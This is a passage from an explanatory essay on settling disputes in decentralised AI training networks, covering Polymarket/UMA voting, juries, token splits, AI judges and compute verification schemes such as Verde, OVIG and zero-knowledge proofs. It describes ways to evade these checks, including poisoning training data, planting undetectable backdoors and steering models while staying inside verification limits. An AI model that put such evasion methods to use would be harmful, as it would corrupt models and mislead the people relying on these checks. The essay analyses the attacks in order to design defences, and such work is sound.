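Sztorc's remedy is to require large deposits and take more from the minority the closer the vote is, up to the whole deposit when the vote is almost even. If each voter has deposited 1,000 coins, a voter who takes the bribe and ends up in a narrow minority loses the 1,000 coins and forgoes the 10 they could have earned. The bribe must therefore be at least 1,011 coins, and the contributor has to set aside 49 × 1,011 = 49,539. This raises the amount an attacker needs, but a successful attack still costs nothing. Buterin suggests we might be comfortable assuming that no attacker has that much money. That is harder to assume when the attacker stands to gain something as valuable as a backdoor.

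Buterin also considered letting each round of voting decide who had been right in the previous round, so that an attacker would have to corrupt every future round. But an attacker who actually pays for one later round can undermine all the earlier ones. Another idea was for voters to coordinate so that 49% take the bribe and 51% vote truthfully, which would force the attacker to pay the bribe. But each truthful voter would then earn more by switching to the false side, so the plan would fail.

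He acknowledged that such schemes might work in practice, because some people are honest even when it costs them money. Bitcoin has a similar theoretical weakness and has survived. The disputed rulings that have attracted the most attention since then involved a simpler problem, which was that voters held a lot of tokens or had bet on the result.

### Claims that stand unless someone disputes them

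Most claims are true and undisputed, so voting on each one is wasteful. UMA, a protocol on Ethereum, accepts a claim unless someone challenges it. Its best-known user is Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events.

After an event ends, someone proposes the result and puts down a deposit, typically $750, according to Polymarket's documentation. Anyone then has two hours to dispute it. If nobody does, the proposal stands, and the proposer gets the deposit back with a reward. A dispute leads to a second proposal, and if someone disputes that too, holders of UMA's token vote on the question. They vote in secret and then reveal their votes. Holders with more tokens have more influence, and those who vote wrongly lose some of theirs. According to Kota, a ruling takes 48 to 96 hours, and people dispute about 1.5% of proposals.

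In March 2025, one of these votes went badly wrong in a market with about $7 million in bets on whether Ukraine would agree to Donald Trump's proposed mineral deal before April. The price of "yes" jumped from 9% to 100% between March 24 and 25, although the two countries had not reached an agreement. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* reports that when users challenged the "yes" result, a large holder of UMA tokens cast a substantial number of votes for it, and the result stood. A news report, *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker*, identified the holder's wallet as BornTooLate.Eth.

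Polymarket conceded that the market had "resolved against the expectations of our users" but refused refunds. Under UMA's rules, people who had voted "no" incurred the penalty for voting wrongly. If the critics are right about the facts, the system slashed the people who told the truth. The blockchain shows how each wallet voted, but it can't show whether the large holder was lying, had read the rules unusually, or had bet on the result.

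Few people need to cooperate to win such a vote. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, found that the five largest UMA wallets controlled 45.6% of votes and the top 13 more than 65%, enough to pass a ruling. Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion Dollar Polymarket Disputes* attributes about half of all votes on Polymarket disputes over three years to nine wallets. To explain the Ukraine case, *SoK* suggests that smaller voters may be afraid to vote for the truth once a large holder has visibly backed the wrong answer. Secret ballots don't fully prevent this, since a large holder can still announce its vote.

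Many voters also have a financial interest in the result, which few courts would allow a judge to have. Barron's (2026) examined a random sample of 50 Polymarket questions that UMA's voters had decided. In 36 of them, some voters had bet on the question, and all of those voters voted the way they had bet. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) describes a *Wall Street Journal* analysis that also found that voters had often bet on the questions they decided. These findings don't prove that anyone voted dishonestly, because someone who sincerely thinks the answer is "no" would both bet on "no" and vote for it.

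### The arguments are often about words

In several later disputes, everyone knew what had happened. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes a market worth over $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some users called that a suit, while others objected that it had no tie or wasn't a matching set. UMA's voters chose "no".

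In 2026, Polymarket traders bet on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by May 31. The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) reports that the company sold 32 bitcoins between May 26 and 31 but disclosed the sale only on June 1, after the deadline. The token holders settled on "no" with 98.6% of the voting power, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026), and many traders were furious. The same month, a $345 million market on peace with Iran stalled over whether an interim agreement could count as "permanent", as Dina (2026) reports in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*. By December, a market about old bitcoin wallets had reached its final review after users challenged two "yes" proposals, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts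 Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review*.

If people can't agree on what a suit is, they will struggle to agree on what counts as "poisoned" or "low-effort" data. Training rules will need definitions at least as careful as a betting market's, and contributors will look for gaps in them.

In August 2025, UMA's token holders voted for a contract that lets only people on an approved list propose results for Polymarket. UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) states that anyone can still dispute a proposal. The list had 177 addresses by November, and UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that wrong proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month. These are UMA's own figures, and they compare only two months, so the later questions may have been easier. The change does not affect the final vote.

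Polymarket says in its defence that only 0.2% of its contracts ever reach a vote. Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage* quotes that figure but also reports that the company's founder, Shayne Coplan, called the process "messy" and promised fixes. Polymarket's planned POLY token may replace UMA's votes, according to The Paypers' *Polymarket overhauls exchange infrastructure, launches USDC-backed Polymarket USD token*. Changing the token wouldn't by itself stop a few people from buying a lot of it.

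The low dispute rate is less reassuring for AI training. People dispute a bet because they can see that the result is wrong and will lose money if it stands. A participant in a training network may not know that someone else's update is bad, in which case two hours without a dispute is weak evidence that the update is good.

### Juries and committees

Kleros, a dispute service on Ethereum, replaces the mass vote with a jury. It draws jurors at random from people who have locked up its token as a deposit, and a larger deposit improves the chance of selection. Jurors who vote with the majority share a fee, and the others lose part of their deposit. The losing party can pay to appeal to a larger jury, and the jury typically grows from 3 jurors to 7 and then 15 over successive appeals.

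Choosing jurors at random makes it harder for an attacker with a moderate share of the tokens to win. With 20% of the deposits, an attacker has about a 10% chance of controlling a jury of three, 3% for a jury of seven and 0.4% for a jury of 15. But appeals to larger juries help an attacker that holds a majority. With 60% of the deposits, its chances rise from 65% to 71% and then 79% for the same jury sizes. *SoK* also suggests choosing jurors by subject, which would help in AI cases, since most token holders can't read a training log. But the pool of qualified jurors would be small, and so easier to bribe. Jurors also earn money by agreeing with each other, so the P + epsilon attack applies to them.

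An appointed committee avoids that problem because its members don't have to guess what others will say. Kalshi, a betting exchange regulated in the United States, has its staff check each event against sources named in advance, and sends ambiguous cases to an Outcome Review Committee. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes the method as having a staff member with good judgment decide. Kota considers this fast and accountable but doubts it could handle the thousands of markets that decentralised platforms run at once.

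Committees can also examine confidential material, such as a hospital's records, that nobody would show to anonymous token holders. This is an advantage for AI training that betting markets don't need. But a corrupt or careless committee could slash honest workers, as Eigen Labs points out. Kalshi answers to a regulator, and an anonymous network would need some substitute. A committee with public names, written reasons and a right of appeal would start to resemble an ordinary arbitration service that collects fines automatically.

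### Splitting the token

Buterin's own response to bribery, a 2015 design, lets users settle disputed results. The voting system normally follows the majority, but anyone who thinks a result is false can put down a large deposit and "raise the alarm". The system then splits into two copies, each with its own currency. Each copy treats a different answer as true and rewards those who gave it. Users choose which copy to keep using.

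If P is again 10 coins, raising the alarm requires a deposit of 500. Suppose the majority lied and users soon abandon the copy in which the lie is accepted as true. A voter who went along with the lie would have earned 10 coins if nobody had objected, but one who voted truthfully and raised the alarm gains 550. Raising a false alarm against an honest majority loses 600. The bribed majority can no longer decide the outcome, because its winnings are in a currency that nobody wants. This depends on users recognising the truth and caring enough to act on it.

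EIGEN applies this idea to a token that can back many different services. If most of the people with deposits behind a service collude, a challenger can publish a new version of the token that leaves out the culprits' holdings. The challenger must destroy some of their own old tokens, which discourages frivolous challenges. Everyone else decides which version to value. If they prefer the new one, the culprits' tokens become worthless without Ethereum itself having to split.

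The challenge must also remove a minimum share of all tokens, because switching inconveniences everyone. If the total value stays the same and the split removes a share f, each remaining token is worth 1/(1 − f) times as much. Removing 20% would raise its value by a quarter, which compensates the remaining holders for switching.

Eigen Labs wants to split the token only where guilt is beyond a reasonable doubt, and calls such splits a "last-resort nuclear option". When it launched the token, it had implemented the design only to a limited extent. Splitting the token is far too drastic for most training faults. Nobody will replace a currency because one contributor lowered the precision of some arithmetic. If a backdoor is suspected, the community might disagree about the evidence and keep using both versions of the token.

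### An AI model as judge

AI models can read far more evidence than a jury, and more cheaply. Gensyn, a company building a network for AI training, offers Judge, a system in which a model evaluates other models' answers. Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* emphasises that outsiders can verify each evaluation. Several providers run the same judging model, using special code that makes the arithmetic give identical results on different machines. If the providers' results differ, the software finds the exact operation where they diverged. BlockEden.xyz's *Gensyn Judge* (2026) dates Judge's launch to late April 2026.

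This verifies that the declared model produced the verdict. The verdict can still be wrong, in which case every honest provider will reproduce the same mistake. Gensyn started with bets on reasoning problems and mentions dispute resolution as a possible later use.

Kota tested three AI models on settling 1,189 past Kalshi markets. The best model got 82.4% right, and a vote weighted by the models' confidence got 83.4%. Voting added little because the models tended to make the same mistakes. When the models debated, accuracy fell to about 76%, as confident models persuaded others to change correct answers. All three agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions and were right on 97.9% of those. Kota proposes settling such cases automatically and sending the rest to people.

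GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama-3.3-70B are all weak by the standards of late 2026, so current models would probably do better. Even 97.9% accuracy means roughly one wrong ruling in 47. That may be acceptable for a small bet, but it is a lot if each mistake costs an honest person their deposit.

Wen and colleagues tested models on a harder set of 259 Polymarket questions that users had disputed. The best model matched UMA's final ruling in 89.6% of them. This measures agreement, not accuracy, so a model that copied UMA's errors would score higher than one that corrected them.

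Unlike a human judge, a judge that anyone can run lets a dishonest contributor test poisoned data against it in private, as many times as they like, and submit only what passes. Keeping the judge secret would prevent this, but outsiders couldn't verify it.

### When the truth is expensive to see

These systems mostly assume that somebody can find out the truth with little effort, which is reasonable for the price of bitcoin. Eigen Labs cites the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who found that people manage shared resources well only when they can easily spot violations.

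A contract can check for contradictory commitments and missed on-chain deadlines without observers, so these faults don't depend on the assumption. A deadline for sending files off-chain does, but other participants can satisfy the assumption by running software that watches for the files.

A wrong training step can be detected by replaying it, but this is expensive. Suppose a voter earns 10 coins for agreeing with the majority, and replaying the step costs 200 coins' worth of computing. No voter who cares about money will replay it. They will all choose the answer they expect from everyone else, probably that the work was fine, and the unanimous vote will look like strong evidence even though nobody checked the work. Narrowing a dispute to one small operation can greatly reduce the cost of checking, and a network can pay people specifically to check.

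False provenance fails the test more seriously. If a contributor claims that people wrote answers that came from a chatbot, the text alone may not reveal this, however much is spent on checking. From the text, a jury can only judge how plausible the claim sounds. Sometimes outside evidence, such as an earlier copy of the same text on a website, could allow observers to agree.

People can rule on crude data poisoning, since anyone who reads gibberish can recognise it. They can't reliably rule on subtle poisoning, partly because nobody reads most of the data, and an attack like the one by Souly and colleagues needs only 250 documents. Even someone who finds a suspicious document has to show that the contributor meant harm or broke a specific rule.

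A backdoor stays hidden until someone discovers its trigger, which ordinary testing is unlikely to find by chance. After that, anyone can see the behaviour, but someone still has to trace it to one contributor among many, who may have withdrawn their deposit months earlier.

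## Can a false claim about training computation be proved?

A false compute claim looks like the easiest to prove of the faults that a blockchain can't observe, because an outsider can in principle replay the work from a checkpoint and compare results. But two machines that do the same work correctly often get slightly different results.

### Why honest machines disagree

Computers do most AI arithmetic with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, and just above 16,777,216 that leaves room only for even numbers. Adding 16,777,216, 1 and 1 therefore gives different totals, depending on which pair the computer adds first:

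(16,777,216 + 1) + 1 = 16,777,216

16,777,216 + (1 + 1) = 16,777,218

If the computer adds the ones to the large number one at a time, it gets 16,777,217 each time and rounds it back down to 16,777,216. It doesn't have to round if it adds the two ones together first.

Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, split long sums among many cores and then combine the partial totals. *DiFR* (2025) explains, for models already in use, that how they split a sum depends on the chip, the software version and how much other work the machine is doing at the time. *Hawkeye* (2026) also reports that Nvidia's Tensor Cores, the fastest part of its chips for this work, add numbers in ways specific to each hardware design.

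The differences start in the last digits, but training can amplify them. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit of the starting weights led to a vastly different final model. An honest provider's finished model may therefore differ greatly from an honest checker's. Replay is useful only if the network either makes every machine calculate identically or compares short stretches of training and allows for small differences.

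### Verde: narrowing a dispute to one operation

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) relies on identical calculation. Most of the team work at Gensyn, the company behind the AI judge described earlier. A customer gives the same job to two or more providers and accepts the results if they match. If they don't, a referee has to find out who is wrong. The referee may be the customer, who lacks the hardware to repeat the training.

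The solution comes from earlier work by Canetti, Riva and Rothblum on ordinary computer programs. If two calculations start from the same place and end in different places, there must be a first point at which they part. The referee needs to recompute only that point. Verde finds it in four stages:

1. **Commit to checkpoints.** During training, each provider saves checkpoints at set intervals and hashes them. If the final results differ, both send their lists of hashes to the referee.
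2. **Find the first disputed step.** The referee looks for the last checkpoint on which the lists agree. Both providers rerun the stretch after it, this time saving checkpoints closer together, and send new hashes. They repeat this until only one training step is left.
3. **Find the first disputed operation.** A training step is a long sequence of operations, such as matrix multiplications. Each provider sends a hash for every operation, covering its type, inputs and output, and the referee finds the first pair that differs.
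4. **Rule on that operation.** The referee checks which provider's version is right.

Suppose the job has 8,000 steps and each provider saves 20 checkpoints per round. The original checkpoints are 400 steps apart, so the providers first rerun 400 steps, saving a checkpoint every 20 steps. They then rerun 20 steps, saving a checkpoint at every step. In total they repeat 420 steps, about 5% of the job. With 100 checkpoints per round they would repeat only about 1%, but storing the checkpoints of a model with 8 billion weights would take terabytes instead of a few hundred gigabytes.

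The ruling is often easy. If the providers disagree about which operation comes next, the referee looks it up in the customer's description of the model. If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it back to the checkpoint or earlier operation they agreed on. The referee has to run the operation only if they agree on its inputs and disagree on its output. Even then, one operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the whole model.

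A provider can't change its version of events between the referee's search for the step and the search for the operation. Each checkpoint hash is the top of a Merkle tree, which is built by hashing pairs of hashes together until one remains. The bottom of the tree holds the hashes of the step's individual operations, so changing any of them would change the checkpoint hash that the provider has already sent.

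At the end of a dispute over an output, the evidence against the cheat is a set of agreed inputs and a committed output that doesn't follow from them. This evidence is short and doesn't require anyone to trust the accuser, like a validator's two contradictory votes. Verde therefore makes a false compute claim nearly an objectively attributable fault.

Proving that a claim about training computation is false is not quite possible yet on Ethereum, whose smart contracts have no built-in floating-point arithmetic. Arun and colleagues did not build a contract that could act as referee, leaving that to future work. *Verde*, Gensyn's summary of the research, suggests that a jury could act as referee instead. That would bring back the problems of voting, but they would be much milder because each juror could work out the right answer with little computation.

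The referee will accept the honest result if at least one provider is honest. But if all of them cheat in the same way, their results match and there is no dispute. If they cheat in different ways, the referee exposes all but one and accepts that one's wrong result. The customer therefore needs providers who are unlikely to collude. Arun and colleagues also warn about providers who use the same data centre, since one fault there could affect them all.

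### Making every machine add in the same order

Verde works only if honest providers produce results that are identical bit for bit. Otherwise the referee could blame an honest provider whose result differed only because it used a different GPU. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote RepOps, a library of standard AI operations that always add numbers in the same order.

In matrix multiplication, for example, each entry in the result is a sum of many products. The entries don't depend on each other, so the GPU can calculate them in parallel and in any order. Within each entry, RepOps adds the products one at a time, always in the same order. This slows the GPU somewhat because it can no longer split up the sum.

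Arun and colleagues compared RepOps with the standard software on several Nvidia GPUs:

| Task | GPU | Extra time with RepOps |
|---|---|---|
| Training DistilBERT (66 million weights) | T4 | 258% |
| Training DistilBERT | A100 | 312% |
| Training Llama-3.1-1B (1 billion weights) | T4 | 374% |
| Training Llama-3.1-1B | A100 | 67% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion weights) | A100 | 126% |

The customer also pays for the job at least twice. For the 1-billion-weight model, two providers with A100s would use 2 × 1.67 = 3.3 times as much computing time as one provider running standard software. Using T4s, which are older and have less memory, would raise the factor to 9.5.

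Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* suggests having one provider do the whole job and a second repeat one randomly chosen stretch. This avoids most of the duplicate work, but a provider who cheats on only a few stretches will probably not be caught. The penalty then has to be large enough to deter cheating even when detection is unlikely.

RepOps had two other limits when Arun and colleagues published it. It supported only 32-bit arithmetic, although developers often train at lower precision to save time and memory. It also guaranteed matching results only for jobs that fit on one GPU, and large models need many GPUs.

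Much of the extra computing time needed to make training exactly repeatable comes from supporting different kinds of hardware. Repeatability adds much less when everyone uses the same chips and software. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports 1.6% to 8.2% extra time for a model with 7 billion weights on eight Nvidia H100s. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek made the whole training system for its V4 model repeatable to the last bit. An open network could get the same saving in time by requiring one type of GPU, but it would have to turn away contributors with any other hardware. Gensyn, for example, wants to include machines from data centres to MacBooks.

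Exact matching also cannot distinguish a hardware error from a small act of cheating. GPUs flip a bit without reporting an error about once every 10,000 to 100,000 hours of use, according to figures cited by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. Training a very large model can take around 10 million GPU-hours, so its developer should expect between 100 and 1,000 such errors.

A validator can avoid accidental double votes, but a compute provider can't reliably prevent a flipped bit. In a Verde dispute, an honest provider would probably discover the error when it reran the disputed part of the computation and couldn't reproduce its own hashes. Fair rules would let it admit the mistake then and lose much less than its whole deposit.

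### Why "close enough" was easy to exploit

A checker can accept a result that is close enough instead of demanding an exact match. Jia and colleagues proposed such a scheme, Proof-of-Learning, in 2021. As *SEDULity* (Cao, Doger and Ulukus, 2025) describes it, the trainer saved the model's weights at the end of each stage, and a verifier recomputed the steps that had changed the weights most. If the verifier's weights ended up close to the trainer's, the proof passed.

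Other researchers soon showed how to produce records that passed the check using much less computation than honest training. A second group then argued that the check was even weaker than this attack had shown, and that nobody could build a robust version without a better understanding of deep learning.

Cheats knew which steps the verifier would examine, so they could do those properly and fake the rest. The verifier also reduced the difference between two sets of weights to a single distance, and a large change to a few weights among millions can have little effect on that total.

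Su and colleagues, who designed OVIG, tested how much cheating is possible when a verifier relies on a single distance between weights. They steered models towards chosen wrong answers as strongly as the check permitted. On the image classifier ResNet-152, the manipulation succeeded for 60% of its targets when the verifier compared weights after every step, and for all of them when it compared weights at intervals of ten steps or more. On the language model Qwen3-4B, the manipulation failed when weights were compared after every step but always succeeded when they were compared every 2,000 steps. Su and colleagues had an interest in the result because OVIG is a rival to Proof-of-Learning, and they recreated only Proof-of-Learning's comparison rule, but their results are consistent with the earlier attacks.

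A successor to Proof-of-Learning has verifiers check stages at random, and adds a way to deal with verifiers who only pretend to check. The aim is to show that a cheat would lose money on average, a more modest goal than proving that all the work was done. OVIG also takes this approach.

### OVIG: measuring how much honest machines differ

OVIG also tolerates small differences but measures them in more detail. Until the work is finished, nobody knows which parts of it the checkers will examine.

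First, the customer publishes everything needed for a replay and commits to it on the blockchain. The customer, or someone the customer appoints, also runs a short piece of the job on several kinds of GPU to measure how much honest results differ.

The provider then trains the model, saves its state at regular intervals and posts a fingerprint of all the saved states. Once the fingerprint is posted, the software chooses which stretches of training to examine, using a number that nobody could have predicted, such as the hash of a later block.

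Each committee member loads the saved state at the start of a chosen stretch of training and repeats the training up to the next saved state. This gives the member two sets of weights for the same moment, one from the replay and one from the provider. The member then calculates the gradient for each set on the same batch of data and finds the difference for every weight.

The software sorts these differences by size and compares them with limits at about twenty points along the list, including the middle and the top. Each limit is three times the largest difference found at that point between honest machines, which leaves a safety margin. For example, if the middle difference between honest machines was never more than 2 millionths, the limit there would be 6 millionths. A cheat who alters only a few weights may barely change the middle difference but will produce unusually large differences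 at the top. The software repeats the test with relative differences, and the provider must stay within every limit.

Su and colleagues compare gradients because some training steps make cheating hard to detect from the weights. Clipping, for instance, caps the size of an update, so a very wrong gradient may change the weights only a little.

The committee decides by majority vote. If it rejects any stretch, the provider goes unpaid and loses some or all of its deposit.

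### How well OVIG worked

Su and colleagues calibrated OVIG on ten types of GPU, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD, using two language models, an image classifier and an image generator. They then checked 3,000 honest steps in each setting. Without the safety margin, the system wrongly rejected at most 0.433% of them.

Limits measured for one job also worked fairly well for others. With the safety margin, moving the limits between three GPUs caused no false rejections. Changing the data gave the worst result, with limits measured on a set of maths problems wrongly rejecting 1.1% of stretches from a set of general instructions.

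These rates are for single steps or stretches, but an audit covers several, and one rejection is enough to penalise the provider. If an audit examines 25 stretches and each has an independent 1.1% chance of a false rejection, an honest provider has about a 24% chance of at least one. A 1.1% rate is therefore too high to ignore when people can lose their deposits. The committee vote may reduce the risk, since members with different GPUs won't necessarily make the same mistake, and a customer can avoid the worst case by calibrating on the job's own data.

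The detection results were much better. When Su and colleagues left out a tenth of each batch, reused old gradients, lowered the precision or altered the input data, OVIG caught every case in the stretches it examined. When it checked every step, the differences were typically between 700 and 2 million times the threshold, so these results probably don't depend on a lucky choice of threshold.

They also tested an attacker who knew the limits and stayed just inside them while steering the model towards chosen wrong answers. In each targeted case, the model had only narrowly preferred the right answer. Without a check, the attack succeeded on 86% of the targets for Qwen3-4B and on all of them for the two classifiers. Under OVIG's limits it never succeeded. An ordinary accuracy test would not have caught the attack. In a related experiment, it changed all ten chosen answers while the image classifier's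 overall accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

OVIG can only catch cheating in the stretches it examines. Su and colleagues consider a job of a million steps, divided into 500 stretches of 2,000. If the committee examines 5% of them, or 25, the chance of catching a cheat depends on how many stretches the cheat has altered:

| Stretches altered, out of 500 | Chance that the audit includes at least one |
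|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 100 | More than 99% |

Someone who cheats to save money has to skip many stretches, because each one saves only 0.2% of the work. A saboteur may need to tamper with only one, since 100 manipulated steps were enough to change each chosen answer in the accuracy experiment, and that many could fit in a single stretch. The audit would miss sabotage confined to one stretch 95% of the time.

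With these settings and a committee of five, OVIG added 14.3% to the total computation, not counting calibration. This looks low, since five members who each repeat 5% of a job should add about 25%, unless repeating a step takes less computation than running it originally. Saving the state every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduced the provider's storage from about 100 terabytes to 50 gigabytes. The test trained only about 25 million of Qwen3-4B's 4 billion weights, so both storage figures would be much larger for a job that trains the whole model.

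### What OVIG leaves to trust

Under OVIG, the fault is still intersubjective because a committee decides it by vote. Each member can run a precise test, which is far better than asking token holders for an opinion. But the smart contract counts the votes without checking the replay, so a dishonest majority could slash an honest provider.

The committee also needs access to the training data. Su and colleagues' protocol provides no privacy during an audit and assumes that this data is public, so it wouldn't suit a hospital's records unless the hospital appointed a committee bound by confidentiality. The hospital would then rely on a few known people and contracts, much as it would with an ordinary auditor.

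OVIG covers only cheating that changes the gradients by more than the limits allow. Su and colleagues exclude direct attacks on the optimizer's saved state, the running averages that many training methods use to adjust each update. They also warn that a new model, training method or type of hardware may require new limits.

A network could accept small rounding differences and still use a search like Verde's to narrow a dispute to one operation. *TAO* (2025) describes a protocol that does this. It sets the tolerance for each operation using both mathematical limits on rounding error and measurements from real machines.

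### Proofs that nobody has to replay

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for both the committee and the public data. It lets a provider prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data or the weights, and without anyone repeating the work.

To prove that it did a calculation correctly, the provider writes the calculation as a long list of equations and commits to every intermediate value. It then answers random challenges about those values. If any equation is false, the answers will almost certainly be inconsistent. The resulting proof is small and quick to check. A customer who insisted on such a proof before paying would hardly need the provider to post a deposit, because a provider who cheated couldn't produce one.

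The drawback is that producing the proof takes a lot of computing resources. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that GPUs are designed for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use whole numbers about 256 bits long. The proof must also account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights, this takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and the work fits on a GPU only because the software handles one layer at a time.

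Proving training takes fewer resources than it did in 2024, when Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues presented Kaizen in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*. Kaizen proves full training steps of a small image network. Later systems handle much larger models by proving less. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a kind of fine-tuning that adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes proofs that a model came from a public starting point through an approved training program and a committed dataset. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical to prove every training step of a large language model, and prove only how well the finished model performs.

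| System | What the provider proves | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One training step, 10 million weights, 16 images | 22 minutes, later about 15 | 0.1 seconds |
| zkLoRA | One fine-tuning step on one example, 3 to 13 billion weights | 2 to 4 minutes, plus 3 to 9 for commitments | 2 to 4 seconds |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | One fine-tuning step | 17 to 31 seconds | Under 0.2 seconds |
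| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's score on a short text, 1.1 to 13 billion weights | 41 to 131 seconds for the main operations | Under 0.5 seconds |

The systems ran on different hardware and proved different things, so the times aren't directly comparable. Xia and colleagues estimate that proving a zkLoRA step takes about a thousand times as long as doing it. Proving a step took 249 seconds for the slowest model. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take 29 days on one GPU, not counting the time for commitments. That might be acceptable for a small and very valuable job, but not for training a large model from scratch.

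Proving the final score takes much less computation, because the amount doesn't depend on the length of the training. The provider first commits to the weights, and the auditor then chooses the test questions, so the provider can't tailor the model to them. But the proof doesn't show how the provider trained the model. A provider who skipped half the work still passes if the score is good enough. So does one who planted a backdoor, unless the test questions happen to include the trigger.

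Most of these proof systems replace floating-point numbers with whole numbers because the equations require exact arithmetic. They therefore prove a slightly different calculation from the one a GPU would normally perform in training.

### A design for the largest training runs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that zero-knowledge proofs could work even for the largest models if an auditor checked small random samples of the real floating-point calculation. They aim to let governments verify AI companies' claims about training.

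In this design, the company publishes fingerprints of its data, starting weights and training plan before it begins. During training, its software computes fingerprints of six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step. The auditor also records fingerprints of the traffic between the company's machines. Without that independent record, the company could invent a consistent set of fingerprints for a training run that never happened.

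The auditor then picks a step and random entries from its matrices. The company reruns the step and proves that those entries follow from the values it committed to. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance that a sample of 4,605 misses them all is 0.99^4605, or about 1 in 10^20, but if only 0.01% are wrong, the same sample misses them all 63% of the time.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the company's training costs would rise by 2% to 10%, mostly from making the GPUs give repeatable results. Baker and colleagues had earlier estimated that proving the whole calculation would cost about 500,000 times as much as the training itself.

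The proofs would still be slow. By the new paper's figures, a full sampled proof for one step of a model with 405 billion weights involves about 2.6 × 10^13 elementary checks, and a cluster of 1,024 GPUs can handle about 10^9 per second. Proving a single step would therefore take roughly seven hours, so the auditor could examine only a tiny fraction of a long run in this much detail.

Nobody has built the system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a working demonstration would take about three years and list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving the gradient calculation in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which nobody has done even for a model with a million weights. If that were impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

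The design also does not cover reinforcement learning, mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the neural network for each word), or training runs spread over several sites. An open network of strangers' computers has as many sites as participants, so the design suits a company with one large data centre better than the anonymous networks that use deposits today.

### Trusting the chip

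Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that is meant to stop even the machine's owner from tampering with a program running inside it. The chip signs a statement identifying the program it ran. A smart contract could check that signature much as it checks a validator's, without replaying the computation or relying on a committee.

Xia and colleagues describe trusted hardware as fast, but it requires trust in the chip's manufacturer and in the design of the chip's protected area. According to Gensyn, early versions had several vulnerabilities, and most GPUs lack the feature. Su and colleagues cite more recent research showing that AI programs running in trusted hardware remain exposed to weaknesses in the chip and in the machine around it.

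Signed statements from a chip are particularly hard to rely on in training networks because the person under suspicion owns the machine and can tamper with it in private. If the owner extracted the chip's signing key, they could sign false statements that the contract would accept as genuine. The owner could still lose their deposit, but only if someone discovered the fraud in another way.

For agreements between countries, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also object that only a few companies make such chips, and a government may not trust a foreign supplier. They estimate that designing, certifying and installing special verification chips would take six to ten years.

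### What a passed check shows

An ideal check of the whole job would show that the provider ran the declared computation on the declared inputs. OVIG supports that conclusion only for the stretches the committee examined, and only to within its tolerance. Neither check would establish whether the inputs were clean. Gensyn acknowledges this limit, explaining that Verde guarantees a faithful result from the declared model and data, "not that the model itself is correct".

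Suppose a customer buys a dataset containing 250 poisoned documents like those in Souly and colleagues' experiment, commits to it, and sends it to two honest providers. Both train on every document, their hashes match, and the finished model contains the backdoor. A zero-knowledge proof of the same training would also be valid. Neither provider has broken a rule, so nobody can be slashed for the computation.

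The same checks do help when a compute provider poisons the data. If the provider adds documents to a dataset that the customer has already committed to, its training will no longer match an honest replay. But in a network where participants choose their own data, a participant can commit to poisoned documents, train on them correctly and pass the checks.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that a company could also prove claims about the content of its data, such as that a public classifier flags less than a set share of it. The proof would be only as reliable as the classifier, and anyone planning to poison the data could test their documents on the classifier first.

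## Can poisoning or a backdoor be proved, and pinned on someone?

When honest providers train on documents that a supplier has poisoned, every replay passes. To take the supplier's deposit fairly, someone would have to establish four things in other ways:

- The model has a backdoor, or some other fault that poisoning can cause.
- A particular contribution caused it.
- A particular person or account supplied that contribution.
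- The supplier acted on purpose, or was careless enough to deserve a penalty.

Two signed votes are enough to slash an equivocating validator, but with poisoning each point needs separate evidence.

### Backdoors that no test can find

Sometimes testing can't even show that a model has a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on applications it has kept back. But the company may have planted a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing a few digits of the amount requested, and it could sell this service to applicants.

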